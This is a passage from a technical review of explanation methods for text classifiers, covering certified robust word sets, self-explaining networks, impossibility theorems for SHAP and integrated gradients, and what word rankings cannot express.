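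These worst-case results explain why beam search and local search can't guarantee that no smaller set exists, though they may still find very small sets in ordinary reviews. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021), for example, adapts beam search to look for sets that keep the model's average prediction high.

A subset-minimal robust set is a more practical goal. An algorithm can start with the whole text and try to release one word at a time, keeping a word only if some replacement for it and the words already released would change the label. Testing single words is enough because adding a word to a robust set can't make it less robust. This isn't true with a fixed baseline, where the extra word may be evidence for another label. The result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the words, so this method also returns one explanation out of several. *Bound Propagation meets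 Constraint Simplification* (2026), which removes features in this way, notes that one input may have multiple explanations.

Each test still requires a program called a verifier, which either proves that no replacement changes the label or finds one that does. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) speeds up the verification by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network. The smaller network's output range always includes the original network's output, so a proof for the smaller network also holds for the original.

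### Certified explanations for small text classifiers

La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, go further and find robust sets that are provably the smallest. One of their two algorithms learns from failed attempts. In the "truly charming film" example, if *dull* may replace *charming*, it could run as follows:

1. Propose the empty set. The verifier finds that "truly dull film" changes the label, so every robust set must include *charming*.
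2. Propose {*charming*}. The verifier finds "hardly charming film", so every robust set must also include *truly*.
3. Propose {*truly*, *charming*}. The verifier proves that no permitted replacement changes the label.

At each step, the algorithm proposes the smallest set of words that includes at least one changed word from every counterexample so far. The first proposed set that passes the robustness check is therefore a smallest robust set.

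If the range of allowed replacements is too wide, almost any text can be turned into its opposite, and the only robust explanation is the whole text. This happened with "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" when every embedding could move by just 0.1. La Malfa and colleagues mostly use the $k$ words closest to each word in the embedding space and draw a box around their vectors. The box also contains vectors that don't belong to any word, so a certificate covers more than real replacements, and a failure may come from an input that nobody could type.

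They used these boxes to test explanations from Anchors. Precision is the estimated share of random replacements that keep the label.

| Classifier and dataset | Average precision of Anchors | Explanations that were robust |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, film reviews | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected, Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, film reviews | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional, Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

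Explanations that hold for more than 99% of random replacements can therefore still almost never hold for all of them. The sample was small, though, and Anchors doesn't aim for robustness. The algorithm can also repair an explanation that isn't robust by finding the fewest extra words that make it so.

The same method can check whether a decision depends on words that shouldn't matter, such as the name of a film's director. The researcher excludes those words from the explanation. If no robust set exists without them, changing them alone, within the permitted range, can change the label. The method can therefore prove or rule out such a dependence for that input and range, while a ranking can only suggest one.

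These guarantees are hard to scale. The experiments used fully connected and convolutional networks on texts of at most 100 words. No comparable guarantee appears to exist for large language models, where a single prompt can contain thousands of tokens.

### Networks trained to explain themselves briefly

Bassan and colleagues avoid the search by training the classifier itself to output a sufficient set along with its label. Each training step runs the network twice, first on the full text and then on the words it selected, with the rest replaced. The training objective is

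$$L=L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda L_{\text{faith}}+\xi L_{\text{card}}$$

The first term rewards correct labels, the second rewards predicting the same label on the selected words, and the third penalises large selections. Raising $\xi$ gives shorter explanations that preserve the label less often.

The table compares this approach with two searches. All three are applied to ordinary BERT classifiers for film reviews (IMDb) and sentence pairs (SNLI), and mask tokens replace the unselected words.

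| Method | IMDb: text selected | IMDb: label preserved | SNLI: text selected | SNLI: label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.1% | 39.6% | 10% | 40.2% |
| Sufficient input subsets | 22.6% | 97.9% | 12.7% | 49.3% |
| Trained to explain itself | 29.0% | 98.1% | 39% | 95.9% |

On IMDb, the trained network does about as well as the search by Carter and colleagues but selects more text. Its main advantage there is speed: it takes about a millisecond per explanation, while the search takes 15 seconds. On SNLI, it preserves the label far more often but selects three times as much text. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both tasks. The selections grew to about half the text when the replacements were random words.

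The last two columns for each dataset are measured on test examples and don't certify any individual explanation. Bassan and colleagues trained image classifiers against deliberately difficult replacements, but their text experiments cover only mask tokens and random words. The network also learns to select words and classify the selection at the same time, so it could learn to encode the label in the pattern of masks. Jethani and colleagues found similar hidden codes in L2X, and checking that the same network preserves its label can't detect them.

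### An impossibility theorem for SHAP and integrated gradients

A certificate guarantees the answer to one precise question about one input. Popular attribution methods are instead based on axioms, which are general properties that sound desirable. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two of these axioms together can make an attribution useless for predicting how the model behaves near the input.

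An attribution method is *complete* if the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over a baseline distribution:

$$\sum_j \phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X}[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

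The problem arises even with one feature. Let the input be $x=1$ and the baseline 0, and take two models that both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The first is $f(x)=x$. The second rises to 1.2 at $x=0.8$ and then falls along the line $2-x$. Completeness requires an attribution of $1-0=1$ for both. But increasing $x$ slightly raises the first output and lowers the second, so a user can't tell from the attribution which way to change $x$.

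The theorem generalises this to any two kinds of behaviour near the input. Suppose a user looks at the attribution and decides which of the two the model has. Let specificity be the worst-case probability of being right when the model has the first behaviour, and sensitivity the same for the second. Then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Random guessing does equally well. The theorem assumes that the baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood in question and that the class of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions, as the class of neural networks does. Under these assumptions, the SHAP score alone can't rule out a model that behaves in the opposite way, but this doesn't mean that SHAP is wrong about every model.

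Experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then used attribution methods to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

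The experiments didn't include text, and the theorem applies to text only partly. It covers features that can take many values, such as the coordinates of an embedding. A word that a metric either keeps or deletes has only two states, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to the effect of deleting it.

The theorem can also apply to attributions found by optimisation. For example, the Shapley values minimise infidelity for one choice of perturbations, and they are complete and linear. A beam-search ranking has neither property, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but that isn't evidence that the ranking is informative.

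### Optimising for the task itself

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their task concretely and then look for a method that optimises it directly. Arora and colleagues present Matryoshka Attribution as a way to do this, since the user chooses the loss.

The simplest direct method is to run the model many times. Suppose the question is whether changing one feature by up to $\delta$ can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and the output never changes more than $K$ times as fast as the input. Testing $n$ random values gives

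$$\text{specificity}=1,\qquad \text{sensitivity}=1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{K\delta}\Bigr)^n$$

With $K=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five model runs detect a sensitive feature at least 92% of the time. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%.

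The guarantee applies only to this exhaustive test, not to optimisation in general. Bilodeau and colleagues say that learned masks and RISE often work better than SHAP in practice, but that nobody has proved when these methods are reliable. They leave finding efficient methods with guarantees as an open problem.

Their advice also assumes that the objective measures what the user wants to know. Comprehensiveness measures the effect of deleting words. If the user wants to know whether a loan applicant should rewrite a sentence, or whether a classifier will fail on next month's reviews, comprehensiveness is only a proxy, and even a perfect search can give the wrong answer.

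### What a ranking can't express

However good the search is, a ranking gives no magnitudes and hides interactions between tokens. For example, two invented classifiers can have the same ranking for "great superb film" even though they combine the adjectives differently. One has a confidence of 0.9 if both adjectives are present and 0.5 otherwise, while the other needs only one of them to reach 0.9.

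| | Needs both adjectives | Needs either adjective |
|---|---|---|
| A best ranking | great, superb, film | great, superb, film |
| Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Minimal sufficient sets | {great, superb} | {great}; {superb} |

Deleting *great* has opposite effects on the two classifiers, but their rankings and their scores on Zhou and Shah's target metric are the same. Listing the minimal sufficient sets shows the difference immediately.

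A sufficient set of words can also leave out information that the model used. Camburu and colleagues describe a toy model that adds up the opinions in "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste." The good smell and the bad taste cancel exactly, so {*amazing*, *appearance*} is sufficient, and the explanation omits two of the three opinions that the model used. The Shapley values include all three but don't show that two of them cancel. Camburu and colleagues suggest that giving both kinds of explanation may help.

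Correlated features also make attribution harder. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that scores for groups can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear (carry overlapping information). The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can rank such features differently, so one model's ranking is not necessarily a fact about the data.

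Finally, a ranking covers only the words in the input, but a classifier sometimes relies on the absence of a word. In Zhou and Shah's one-sided tests, a classifier could label a review negative because the planted clue was missing. No ordering of the words in a negative review can express that reason. A verifier can sometimes reveal such a reason because its counterexamples contain new words. The counterexample "hardly charming film" shows that the positive label depended on the absence of *hardly*. But the verifier only replaces words in existing positions, so it would not detect that a label depended on the absence of a whole sentence like "I like this movie."
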